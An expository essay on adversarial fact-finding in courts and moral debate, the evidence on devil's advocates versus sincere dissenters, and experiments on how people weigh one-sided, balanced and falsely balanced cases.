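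Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, tested whether people reason like this when the decisive fact has not come out. Their decision-makers did not, and those in the adversarial version were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial version to divide the money equally. An equal split may be a natural response to two confident parties and no proof, but it rewards a party for successfully hiding the proof.

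There is little other experimental evidence. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experiments that compared the two systems. All four took the disputes as given, leaving out trial costs, settlements and whether the procedure deters wrongdoing.

### When partisans hide what they find

Frankel objected that lawyers are often better off if the truth stays hidden. He thought that most criminal defendants who go to trial did roughly what the prosecution says they did, and that their lawyers must still try to win. A lawyer may decline to listen to a client's tape recordings because knowing their contents would limit what he could decently argue. He may consult several experts until he finds an agreeable one, and word his questions so that a witness gives only the useful part of the answer. The courts wait for the parties to present evidence, "almost never knowing" what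 they have decided to leave out. Frankel added that historians and doctors also search for facts, but without organising the work as a contest.

He based this on his own experience and conversations with other judges, and acknowledged that he had not measured any of it. But others who know the courts have made the same complaint. Thomas (2023), in *Which is better*, quotes the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, who says that lawyers routinely try to discredit opposing testimony whether or not it is true.

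Langbein was especially concerned about coaching. American lawyers go over testimony with their witnesses before trial, so a witness may rehearse one side's version several times before telling it in court. German lawyers have much less contact with witnesses outside court, and the judge questions witnesses first. The German court also usually chooses the expert, which removes the incentive for each side to look for one who favors it. Langbein's objection still allows advocates to argue about the evidence, so it applies more to partisan control of witnesses than to hearing both sides.

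One reply is that the law requires the parties to disclose some evidence. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to hand over important evidence that favours the accused. Frankel agreed that wider disclosure had helped, but described how fiercely prosecutors had resisted it. Defendants have no general duty to hand over evidence of their own guilt.

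The other reply is cross-examination. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and Langbein dismissed this praise as an article of faith. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) examines when it does help courts discover the truth. In the paper's model, a party can't lie but can withhold unfavourable evidence, and the court doesn't know whether such evidence exists. The opponent asks questions designed to suggest that it does. He chooses them to win, so they sometimes make an honest party look dishonest.

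Fluet and Lanzi consider a case in which the plaintiff gathers all the evidence and the court is ready to believe her. If the defendant can cross-examine and nothing follows the cross-examination, the court makes mistakes as often as before given the same evidence, but some mistakes that used to favour the plaintiff now favour the defendant. The plaintiff also expects to win less often, so she puts less effort into gathering evidence, and the court's decisions get worse overall.

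Redirect examination changes this by letting the plaintiff's lawyer ask the question that the cross-examiner deliberately left unasked, so that the plaintiff can explain an answer that looked bad. This sometimes helps a dishonest party too, but in the model it helps honest ones often enough that the court makes fewer mistakes with the same evidence. The plaintiff still has less reason to search for evidence than if nobody could cross-examine her, so the overall benefit depends on how much the questioning reveals compared with how much searching it discourages.

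Defenders of the adversarial trial also say it protects values other than truth. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) derives a lawyer's duties largely from the civil liberties in the US Constitution. On this view, a court may accept that some guilty people will go free so that everyone the state accuses has someone wholly on their side. Frankel accepted the presumption of innocence and a high standard of proof for similar reasons, but he still thought the system gave truth too low a priority.

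### Moral arguments outside court

A defence lawyer can justify withholding evidence because he is protecting an accused person from punishment by the state. A campaigner who argues that a war is just and leaves out the civilian deaths usually has no such justification. Listeners therefore have good reason to expect more candour from moral advocates than from lawyers, but they have fewer ways to enforce it. In a debate about eggs, for example, nobody can make a producer hand over its records of hen deaths, and the producer can legally refuse to answer questions.

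The listener has some advantages over a court, however. *Decision Making and the Law* (Koehler and Meixner, 2013) lists legal rules that restrict access to evidence among the obstacles to accurate verdicts. A private listener doesn't have to follow those rules. She can read whatever she likes, go back to an advocate with new questions, and look for facts that neither side has mentioned. Frankel's reasons for keeping a trial judge passive mostly don't apply to her, since she has no jury to influence and can prepare for as long as she wants.

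She does face the danger that Fuller and Randall described. A listener who has eaten meat all her life has a familiar explanation of why it is acceptable, and if she investigates alone, she may stop once she finds it again. *Inquisitive vs. adversarial rationality*, a forum post that applies the two procedures to private reasoning, argues that in many cases people should not rely on their own inquiry to decide what is true. She could reasonably let committed people on each side search first, then investigate the points where their accounts conflict or that neither side addresses.

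Knowing how hard each side has searched also helps her. If advocates behave like the law students, the side with weaker evidence will keep searching after the other side stops, and the two sides will seem more evenly matched than the evidence warrants. Someone defending a discredited practice may have spent years collecting every study that helps him, while the researchers who disagree have moved on to other questions. She can allow for this by asking how many of his points an ordinary search would have found.

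The case for rewarding advocates who win is harder to apply to campaigners. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, each advocate earns his reward by changing the council's decision, and he needs solid evidence to do that. Campaigners often depend on donors, readers and members who already agree with them, and who may reward a stirring repetition of familiar points as much as a new fact. They then have much less reason to search for evidence than a lawyer who must convince a sceptical court. They have more reason to search when they need to persuade someone who can still say no, as the abolitionists did with Parliament.

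Once a court closes a case, the losing side has little reason to keep investigating, except for an appeal or the occasional retrial. Moral disputes seldom end like that. In 1791 the House of Commons voted down a bill to abolish the slave trade, but the abolitionists could keep collecting evidence and bringing it back to the same House until Parliament passed a bill in 1807.

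## Whether an opposing advocate must believe the case

The law students in the experiment by Lind and colleagues argued for whichever side the experimenters gave them. Nobody asked what they really thought of Adams, and those with weak cases still searched hard for evidence. Mill seems to want more from an opponent, since he wrote in *On Liberty* that a person must hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them". Yet he ended the same paragraph by telling people who have no opponents to imagine some.

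An *authentic dissenter* argues against the prevailing view because they reject it, while a *devil's advocate* argues an assigned case, whatever they believe. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments, and devil's advocates have mostly done worse.

### Mill on real and imagined opponents

Mill thought a student should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, because believers argue in earnest and do their utmost. Teachers on the student's own side state the arguments in their own way and add refutations. Mill argued that a student who learns only from them never meets the arguments in their most persuasive form or feels how hard they are to answer.

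A hired barrister falls between the teacher and the believer. He may doubt his client's case, but he wants it to succeed, whereas the teacher wants the opposing arguments to fail. Mill's complaint therefore only partly applies to him. Mill also thought people could fairly describe a view they rejected. Near the end of the chapter, he praised anyone honest enough to state what their opponents think and hold back nothing in their favour.

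Mill called for imagined opponents only when an important truth has no real ones. People must then invent some, he wrote, and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He expected and welcomed more and more questions being settled over time, but he thought people understand an opinion less well once nobody makes them defend it. He wanted teachers to find a way to make the objections as vivid as if "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" were pressing them on the student. His models included Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates shows people that they don't understand the received opinions they repeat, and medieval disputations, in which students had to defend their own opinion and refute the opposing one.

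Mill added that it would be worse than absurd for people to go to that much trouble to create an opponent and then turn away a real one. Real opponents do work that people would otherwise have to do for themselves, with more effort. His two remarks therefore give an order of preference. People should listen to sincere opponents if there are any, and otherwise invent opponents who feel real.

Both remarks come from a part of the chapter where Mill assumes that the received opinion is true and asks how well people understand it. An invented opponent may be good enough for that, since the student only needs to learn why the objections fail. If the received opinion is false, the people inventing objections are the ones who have so far missed the objection that refutes it. Earlier in the chapter, where Mill allows that the opinion may be false, he speaks well of the devil's advocate whom the Catholic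 Church heard before declaring anyone a saint. But the safeguard he relies on there is a standing invitation to the whole world to prove the opinion wrong.

### What belief might add

A believer may know better arguments, since he has usually known them for years and remembers which ones persuaded him. Mill thought the weakest part of anyone's defence of an opinion was the reply to opponents, which suggests people are poor at guessing what the other side would say. According to the research summary in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice* (2026), assigned devil's advocates can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and their counterarguments may be superficial.

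A lie-detection study, *All mouth and trousers?*, casts some doubt on the idea that an advocate must believe the case. Interviewers asked people for their opinion of some protesters' actions, and some of the people lied. The interviewers then asked everyone to argue against the opinion they had just given. The researchers expected the liars to do this better, because they were now defending what they really thought. Instead, the truth tellers sounded more plausible and clearer, although they were arguing against their own beliefs. The researchers suspect that a change in the wording of the question explains the unexpected result. The liars may also have held back because they had a secret to keep. Still, it seems that people can sometimes argue quite well for a view they reject.

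Belief can also motivate effort. Mill thought one-sided people were usually the most energetic and the most likely to force others to notice a neglected truth. Points and pay also made the law students work hard, but belief may sustain effort for longer. Few clients would have paid a lawyer to keep going as long as the abolitionists did after losing in 1791.

First-hand experience is different from sincerity, though people often confuse the two. Wilberforce believed in abolition but had never made the Middle Passage, so the House needed his witnesses from the trade, whatever they thought of abolition. Mill believed that people cannot fully grasp some truths without experience, but would grasp more if they heard them argued by people who did understand them. An assigned advocate can make up for a lack of experience by finding a witness, but this is harder if he doesn't know enough about the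 practice to tell which witnesses to look for.

Finally, a listener may respond differently to an advocate who believes the case, and with good reason. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of a conclusion and meets a man who has seen the same evidence and disagrees. If people like him get such questions right 70 per cent of the time, and his mistakes are independent of hers, his disagreement alone should lower her confidence to about 63 per cent. If he disagrees because someone told him to, only his arguments should change her confidence.

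### Identical arguments from a believer and a role-player

In two experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues kept the arguments the same and varied whether the dissenter was playing a role. Nemeth describes both experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one experiment, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Pretests had shown that people would favour a low figure, and every participant chose one below $150,000. The researchers had programmed all the messages that seemed to come from the other three members. Two of these members always appeared to agree with the participant. Depending on the condition, the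 third also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many thoughts were original rather than paraphrases of what the participants had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial position.

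Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether it would help if the group knew what the devil's advocate believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, while the experimenters' accomplice typed the same prepared comments in every group. Some groups took her for a sincere dissenter. The others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Of these groups, some did not know her own opinion, some knew she agreed with the majority, and some knew she believed what she was arguing. Afterwards, the participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

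People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced any of the devil's advocates. What the group knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion made no significant difference.

The researchers used a script, so a believer's greater knowledge, effort or experience cannot explain either result. Both experiments test only the listener's response. They show that this response can matter by itself, but they do not measure how much a believer's better arguments would add.

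The hardest results to explain come from the groups who knew that the devil's advocate believed what she said. Listeners who treat a person's disagreement as evidence, as in the 63 per cent example, should have taken her as seriously as the sincere dissenter, since everyone knew that both believed the case, but apparently the participants did not. Belief may therefore matter less than speaking up without being asked. Nemeth suggests in Spirituality & Health that someone playing a role shows none of a real dissenter's courage, and that listeners treat him differently because they cannot hope to change the mind of a person who is acting. These are plausible guesses, but the experiments did not test them.

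Nemeth goes further and says that devil's advocates appear to backfire by making listeners more convinced that they were right all along. But she compares devil's advocates only with sincere dissenters. Showing that they backfire would require a comparison with the groups that heard no dissent, and she does not report how those groups' thoughts divided between the two sides. She also omits the sample sizes and the size of the differences, so the results deserve less confidence than the neat design might suggest.

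People can think about both sides without reaching a better answer. The injury case could not show whether their answers improved, because nobody knew the right compensation. Many moral questions also lack a known right answer. Nemeth values the extra thinking in itself and argues that dissent stimulates it even when the dissenter is wrong. She does not expect the dissenter to win often. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 per cent of the time.

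### Groups whose members really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how people search for information rather than what they think afterwards. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option. In others, one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers wanted to know how strongly each group favoured information that supported the option it already liked.

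Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent this bias. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, which makes sense if people stop looking for contrary evidence once they feel sure.

The dissenters in this study held their own opinions instead of following a script, so the study tests several of the reasons for sincerity at once. A member who really preferred another option may have known better arguments for it, pressed them harder, or won more attention because he meant them. There may also be a simpler explanation. A member who prefers option B wants to read about it, so the group's search may become more balanced even if he persuades nobody. Neither this study nor either of Nemeth's experiments involved first-hand experience of a practice.

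This result is probably more useful than Nemeth's to a listener worried about filtered evidence, because it concerns whether people look for what the first advocate left out, and because the participants were working adults who had formed real preferences. But it doesn't show which feature of a sincere dissenter someone would have to copy.

None of these experiments tested whether the groups reached the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts. Groups made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. This supports real dissent, but the study didn't compare it with a devil's advocate.

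The results of a later experiment were more favorable to assigned dissent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. They again formed groups of three that agreed or disagreed at the outset, and had some groups appoint a devil's advocate. The tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Assigning the role may have given members who already disagreed a regular opportunity to say so. However, the researchers discuss whether persisting less was rational.

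Devil's advocates also look better when compared with no opposition. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk, who found in a 1990 summary of the research that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. This is compatible with Nemeth's finding that sincere dissenters are better still, but harder to reconcile with her suggestion that devil's advocates make people think worse.

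Direct replications of either Nemeth experiment are hard to find, and the closest are the experiments by Schulz-Hardt, Greitemeyer and their colleagues. Later reviews mostly favour real dissent. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, conclude that dissent should be authentic to stimulate new thinking, though the field they review includes Nemeth's own work. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* also reads the research as favouring natural over contrived dissent. Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009), in *Dissent as a facilitator*, were more cautious and called for further research on how organisations could best use dissent. Some researchers still recommend assigning the role. For example, *Optimizing Decision-Making Processes in Times of COVID-19* advises groups to appoint a "strategic dissenter".

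A sincere dissenter probably helps a small group more than one of its own members playing the part, but it is unclear how much more. The experiments used short discussions of compensation, management and money, and no participant had to reconsider a practice they had taken part in all their lives.

### The case for assigned advocates

Barristers argue the case they are instructed to argue. In England, the "cab-rank rule" generally obliges them to take a case within their field if they are free and the client can pay a proper fee, whatever they think of the client. Without a rule like this, people whom everyone already believes guilty would have the most trouble finding a lawyer.

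The cab-rank rule also stops the lawyer's own opinion from influencing the verdict. If lawyers defended only clients they believed, jurors would learn something from seeing that a respected lawyer had taken the case, and more from hearing that several had refused it. Under the rule they learn very little from either, so they have to look at the evidence.

Nemeth's results may apply less to courts than to committees. In her experiments, a lone devil's advocate faced people who all seemed sincere, so if participants discounted arguments from someone playing a role, they discounted only one side. In a trial, both lawyers are doing a job, so jurors who discount what hired people say should discount both. Jurors must also hear both cases in full before they decide, while a group that already agrees can stop thinking about the question at any time.

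Another argument for assigned advocates is that some people would never dare to dissent in their own name. A junior doctor may think a hospital treats dying patients badly, or a farmer's son may have come to dislike keeping animals in cages. If someone assigns them the opposing case, they can raise their doubts without admitting they hold them. Their arguments may be as well informed as any sincere dissenter's.

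The role protects secret dissenters by leaving listeners unsure whether the speaker means it. If Nemeth is right, that uncertainty is part of what makes devil's advocates easy to dismiss. The protection may also be weaker than people assume. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice* cites research suggesting that people who constantly play the part can end up disliked or isolated, and proposes giving the job to an AI agent instead. Varol (2018), in a blog post inspired partly by Nemeth's work, says that groups liked devil's advocates and authentic dissenters about equally. A blog post is weak evidence, but if the claim is right, a secret dissenter who plays the role loses some influence and gains little goodwill. Group members could take turns at the role so that nobody becomes the permanent opponent. They could also make real dissent safer by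 agreeing on ground rules that allow for disagreement, as *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* recommends.

Assigning someone a case can also change how that person reads the evidence. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, asked people whether college education should be general or prepare students for a career. He led them to expect to write an essay for one side, then had them judge the validity of a standard set of arguments for both sides. Those who expected to defend their own position mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others. Those who expected to argue against their own position accepted nearly equal numbers of arguments from each side.

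An assigned advocate may give a case a fairer reading than its believers do, at least while preparing, and may even come to accept some of it. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) found in two studies that people who argued against their own attitudes persuaded themselves more when the position they argued for had minority support than when it had majority support. A listener who knows of no opponent could write out the case against her own view. An AI model can also be told to argue against its own stance, though that raises separate questions about what arguments it can find.

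The investment firm Finchwood Capital does something similar. Nemeth told Schlitz that once the firm has chosen a stock to buy, it requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and its author has to answer questions about it. Nemeth doubts the value of devil's advocates, but she considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. She offers no experiment to support that, but the memo might do better than a colleague who raises objections for ten minutes, because its author has to work on the opposing case and take it seriously for longer than most people ever do. Mill asked teachers to use a similar method.

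The Catholic Church has heard from opponents assigned to argue a case and from one who believed it. According to Spirituality & Health, it began in 1587 to have a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and believed it. He complained, among other things, that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

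Hitchens was as sincere as Mill wanted an advocate to be, but a Church that wants converts was unlikely to accept his complaint that Mother Teresa sought them. Someone inside the Church would have known which objections it would take seriously and might have examined the miracles instead. But an insider may never question what he and the judge both take for granted. Mill found this fault in the medieval disputations, where both students took their premises from authority. A meat-eater whose friends ask him to argue for vegetarianism might notice that they treat dogs and pigs very differently, but someone who has refused meat for thirty years is more likely to ask why their enjoyment of meat should count for so much.

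## How people weigh two opposing cases

The naive listener in the ten-consideration example reached the right answer once she had heard both advocates. She gave every consideration the same weight and had no opinion to protect. Psychologists have tested how closely real people resemble her, studying some with no stake in a dispute and others who had already taken a side.

### Hearing one case or both

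In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky asked 137 students about six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager told David Thornton, a visiting union representative, that he would be arrested unless he met employees in a back room or left. Thornton refused to change his routine, the police handcuffed him for trespassing, and he later sued for false arrest.

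All the students read a neutral summary of each dispute. Some then read one party's arguments, some read both parties', and some read neither. Those who read both acted as jurors and voted individually. All the students predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number.

The researchers made it easy for students to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly told the students that the jurors had read both sides, and the arguments were predictable and added no facts to the summary.

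| What the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the range | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who read only one side favored it, most strongly when the two sides were about equally persuasive. They were also slightly more confident than students who read both sides, as their narrower ranges show. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments made larger errors than those who read both sides, but students who read only the defendant's arguments did not.

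The effect was larger still when 203 other students watched actors deliver the arguments on video. Students predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff if they saw only the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 if they saw only the defendant's lawyer, and 9.9 if they saw both. Brenner and colleagues think people feel confident when their information is consistent, and a single advocate's case is usually consistent.

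A final experiment tested a correction. All the students read only one side, but half of them first said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The average gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students who were asked expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so those who weren't asked had probably failed to think about the other side rather than thought poorly of it.

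A single question therefore removed more than half of the bias without an opposing advocate. This worked because the students already had all the facts. A member of Parliament who didn't know about the lash would not have learned of it from such a question. The experiments also measured how well students predicted other students' votes, so they don't show that hearing both sides led anyone to the right verdict.

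### Listeners who have already taken a side

The students had no reason to care whether Thornton won. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied people who did care about the question. They chose 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, they read the result first, then the methods, some criticisms and the replies.

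Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5, on a scale from −8 to 8, and the study that found none at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and find fault with evidence that doesn't. After reading about both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become less so, so the same evidence had apparently widened their disagreement.

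When the students had seen only the results, both groups reported moving towards whatever each study had found. The groups moved apart after reading the details and criticisms, which gave each group reasons to dismiss the study it disliked. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, similarly found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Two advocates who criticise each other's evidence may therefore give each half of a divided audience objections to the evidence it dislikes.

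It is sometimes reasonable to doubt evidence because it conflicts with what one already believes. A doctor who gets a highly implausible blood result is right to suspect a laboratory error before doubting everything else she knows about the patient. But if she accepts only the results that fit her diagnosis, she can't count them as strong new evidence for it.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment but told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no real difference. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this removed the bias. People who are told to be fair presumably think they already are, while the second instruction gives them something specific to check. A listener impressed by a campaigner's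 survey of 40 farms can likewise ask what she would have said about an industry survey of the same size.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people and got very similar results. They nevertheless reject the conclusion that mixed evidence drives people apart. Everyone in 1979 read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. The students also estimated their own change of opinion, which people may not do well. According to Guess and Coppock, later experiments that measured opinions before and after found no polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call such polarization real but infrequent.

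Guess and Coppock ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned people to read two studies supporting deterrence, two studies against it, one of each, or a combination that included inconclusive studies. Supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they received. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. The information about gun control had little effect on anyone. Still, people can apparently object to a study and shift their views towards its findings.

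Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, drew on 20 survey experiments and found that information shifted people's views slightly and durably in the direction it supported, with similar effects across different people. If effects are similar, people who disagree will move in the same direction and still disagree. Suppose one person is 80 per cent sure that a practice is acceptable and another is only 20 per cent sure. A favourable consideration that multiplies the odds by 1.5 takes them to 86 and 27 per cent, and an equally strong objection returns them to where they started. Neither has reasoned badly, but hearing two equally good cases has not brought their views closer.

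People may also change their moral conclusions less than the factual beliefs behind them. Reading two studies that supported deterrence, rather than two that opposed it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but, on the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, by only 0.23 among opponents. Many opponents presumably think executions are wrong whether or not they deter murder, so they had little reason to change their minds. An advocate who wants to persuade them has to address that moral objection as well as the crime figures.

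### Mill's bystander

Mill thought free discussion often made partisans more sectarian, because they rejected a truth more violently when an opponent proclaimed it. He wrote that the collision of opinions instead benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". He still defended free discussion because he thought it far more dangerous for people to hear only one side.

Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment allows a rough test because it included moderates as well as supporters and opponents of a higher wage. Participants watched two short videos and then named the hourly minimum they wanted. The table shows how far two videos on the same side shifted the average answer, compared with one video on each side.

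| Participants | Two videos for a rise | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

Moderates moved more than opponents, but supporters moved about as much as moderates in one direction and more in the other. If only bystanders learned from argument, moderates should have moved much more than both other groups.

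Watching one video on each side didn't push the groups apart either. All three groups named a minimum wage about 50 cents higher than people who watched irrelevant videos did. This may be only because the videos mentioned particular wages, since support for raising the minimum wage showed no similar increase. However, one of the four opposing pairs of videos left opinions more spread out than the irrelevant videos did. Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen if some people moved further than others in the same direction.

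Mill, however, was describing people in the middle of a quarrel, and watching two videos alone is much calmer. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2025) came closer to a quarrel. It asked people which issues mattered most to them and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments about those issues. Reading short arguments on both sides did not harden people's positions, and neither did reading a longer, civil argument against their own side, but harsh attacks made their views more extreme.

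This suggests that partisans resist an opponent's tone more than the side the opponent is on. Velez and Liu also cite research by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, who found that a persuasive message kept most of its effect even when people learned that their own party's leader disagreed with it. If so, Mill's preference for opponents who argue in earnest has a drawback, because someone who sincerely thinks meat-eating is monstrous may find it hard to say so politely. A hired or assigned advocate may find it easier to stay civil. Mill noticed that people with unpopular opinions get a hearing only by "studied moderation of language", while defenders of the prevailing view can be as abusive as they like. He thought this unfair and wanted the public to restrain the stronger side's abuse first.

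Opinion scales can also miss some of the learning Mill hoped for. He thought that in most disputes each side has part of the truth, so a bystander might learn something from both and reach a view that neither advocate holds. Someone who began by supporting the death penalty and now supports it only for murderers who kill again in prison has learned something, but might give the same answer as before on a seven-point scale.

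### Who speaks last

The order of the cases should not matter if their content is the same. The listener in the ten-consideration example ends at 31 per cent whether she hears the four favourable points first or last. But criminal procedure differs between countries on who speaks last. In US federal trials, the prosecution gives the first and last closing arguments, while German law gives the defendant the last word.

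Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested whether the order of evidence affects verdicts, using an invented case about money stolen from a company safe. Participants read the evidence once, without being able to go back, and then decided whether an employee was guilty. In the larger of two experiments, with 332 people, participants were least likely to convict the employee when they read the evidence in his favour last. Among those who also gave a provisional verdict halfway through, the estimated conviction rates were 33 per cent when the favourable evidence came last, 45 per cent when the two kinds alternated, and 58 per cent when the incriminating evidence came last.

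In the first experiment, people's estimates of the probability of guilt showed the same pattern, but the direct effect on verdicts was not statistically significant. Engel and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the results. They tested the order of the evidence without speeches from lawyers, and a long trial might weaken or strengthen the effect.

The order in which experienced judges read about a case also seems to affect their judgment. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real criminal cases to 40 Polish criminal judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Whatever they read last had more influence on their ratings of guilt, with no clear difference between the groups. Most of them probably read the summaries at home, where nobody could check the reading order,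 but a later laboratory experiment found the same effect.

Some participants rated the suspect's guilt after reading the first half of a case as well as at the end. Their final ratings moved further towards the conclusion supported by the second half than the ratings of people who had read the first half without rating guilt at that point. Engel and colleagues found no overall effect from asking for a provisional verdict, so it is unclear whether listeners should avoid making up their minds between speakers.

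In other experiments, speaking first has helped more. Engel and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment by Stone in which the side that people read first had a clear advantage. When the last speaker has an advantage, it can be small. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants estimated the probability of guilt at 0.75 when a strong prosecution case came last and 0.72 when it came first.

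How speakers handle each other's evidence may matter as much as the order in which they speak. In a 1962 experiment by Insko, the second side gained an advantage when it answered the opposing evidence and the first side had not. When people knew from the start that the case was in dispute, the first side gained an advantage if it alone dealt with the opposing evidence. A moral advocate who speaks first might therefore benefit from raising the main objections himself. A private listener has a simpler protection than a court does, since she can reread the first case before deciding.

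### When equal time misleads

A listener who correctly weighs everything she hears can still go wrong if someone makes two unequal cases look equal. Suppose 4 considerations favour a practice and 16 count against it, and a television host gives each side time for four. The naive listener ends up 50 per cent confident in the practice, but hearing all 20 considerations would have left her less than 1 per cent confident. This is *false balance*, presenting two cases as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Advocates can create some of it without a host, as the law students with weak cases did by searching harder than their opponents.

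Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, studied news articles about the claim that vaccines cause autism, which the scientific evidence does not support. People who read an article that balanced the claim against its denial became less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and were more likely to think experts were divided.

Derek Koehler, who had worked on the experiments about one-sided evidence, found that people can misjudge expert consensus even when they are told how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), he showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side. Although they could see the numbers, those who read the comments were worse at telling the claims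 that nearly all the economists agreed on from those that divided them. People seem to give one articulate dissenter more weight than his share of the panel warrants.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reports experiments on climate change in which explicit statements of the weight of evidence reduced the effect of false balance on readers. These statements tell readers which view most experts hold.

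The same correction works for the factual part of a moral dispute. If most researchers think hens in small cages suffer, a moderator can say so. The weight of the moral considerations is much harder to state. The listener would learn something from a count of the philosophers who oppose cages, but philosophers can share the assumptions of their time, and they have no measurements to settle how much a hen's suffering matters. If the moderator supplies that weight himself, he makes the listener's judgment for her. He would do better to say which factual claims are well supported and leave the moral comparison to her.

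### Moral questions that seem settled

Some people think certain moral questions should not have a second advocate. If a teacher assigns half a class to argue that slavery was acceptable, the exercise may suggest that the question is still open, as the balanced articles did with vaccines. A talented student may also win with a bad argument. Students whose ancestors were enslaved have to listen to classmates argue that those ancestors were rightly treated as property, a burden the other students don't share. Everyone in the room already knows that slavery was wrong, so it is hard to see what they gain from the debate.

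Mill chose to defend free discussion in the cases least favourable to him, including commonly accepted moral doctrines. He thought calling an opinion immoral was the most dangerous reason for refusing to hear it, because it had led people to their worst mistakes. The Athenians who condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young honestly believed he was guilty. The history of slavery supports Mill, since the people in power in several southern US states also thought the question was settled when those states made it a crime in the 1830s to circulate abolitionist writing.

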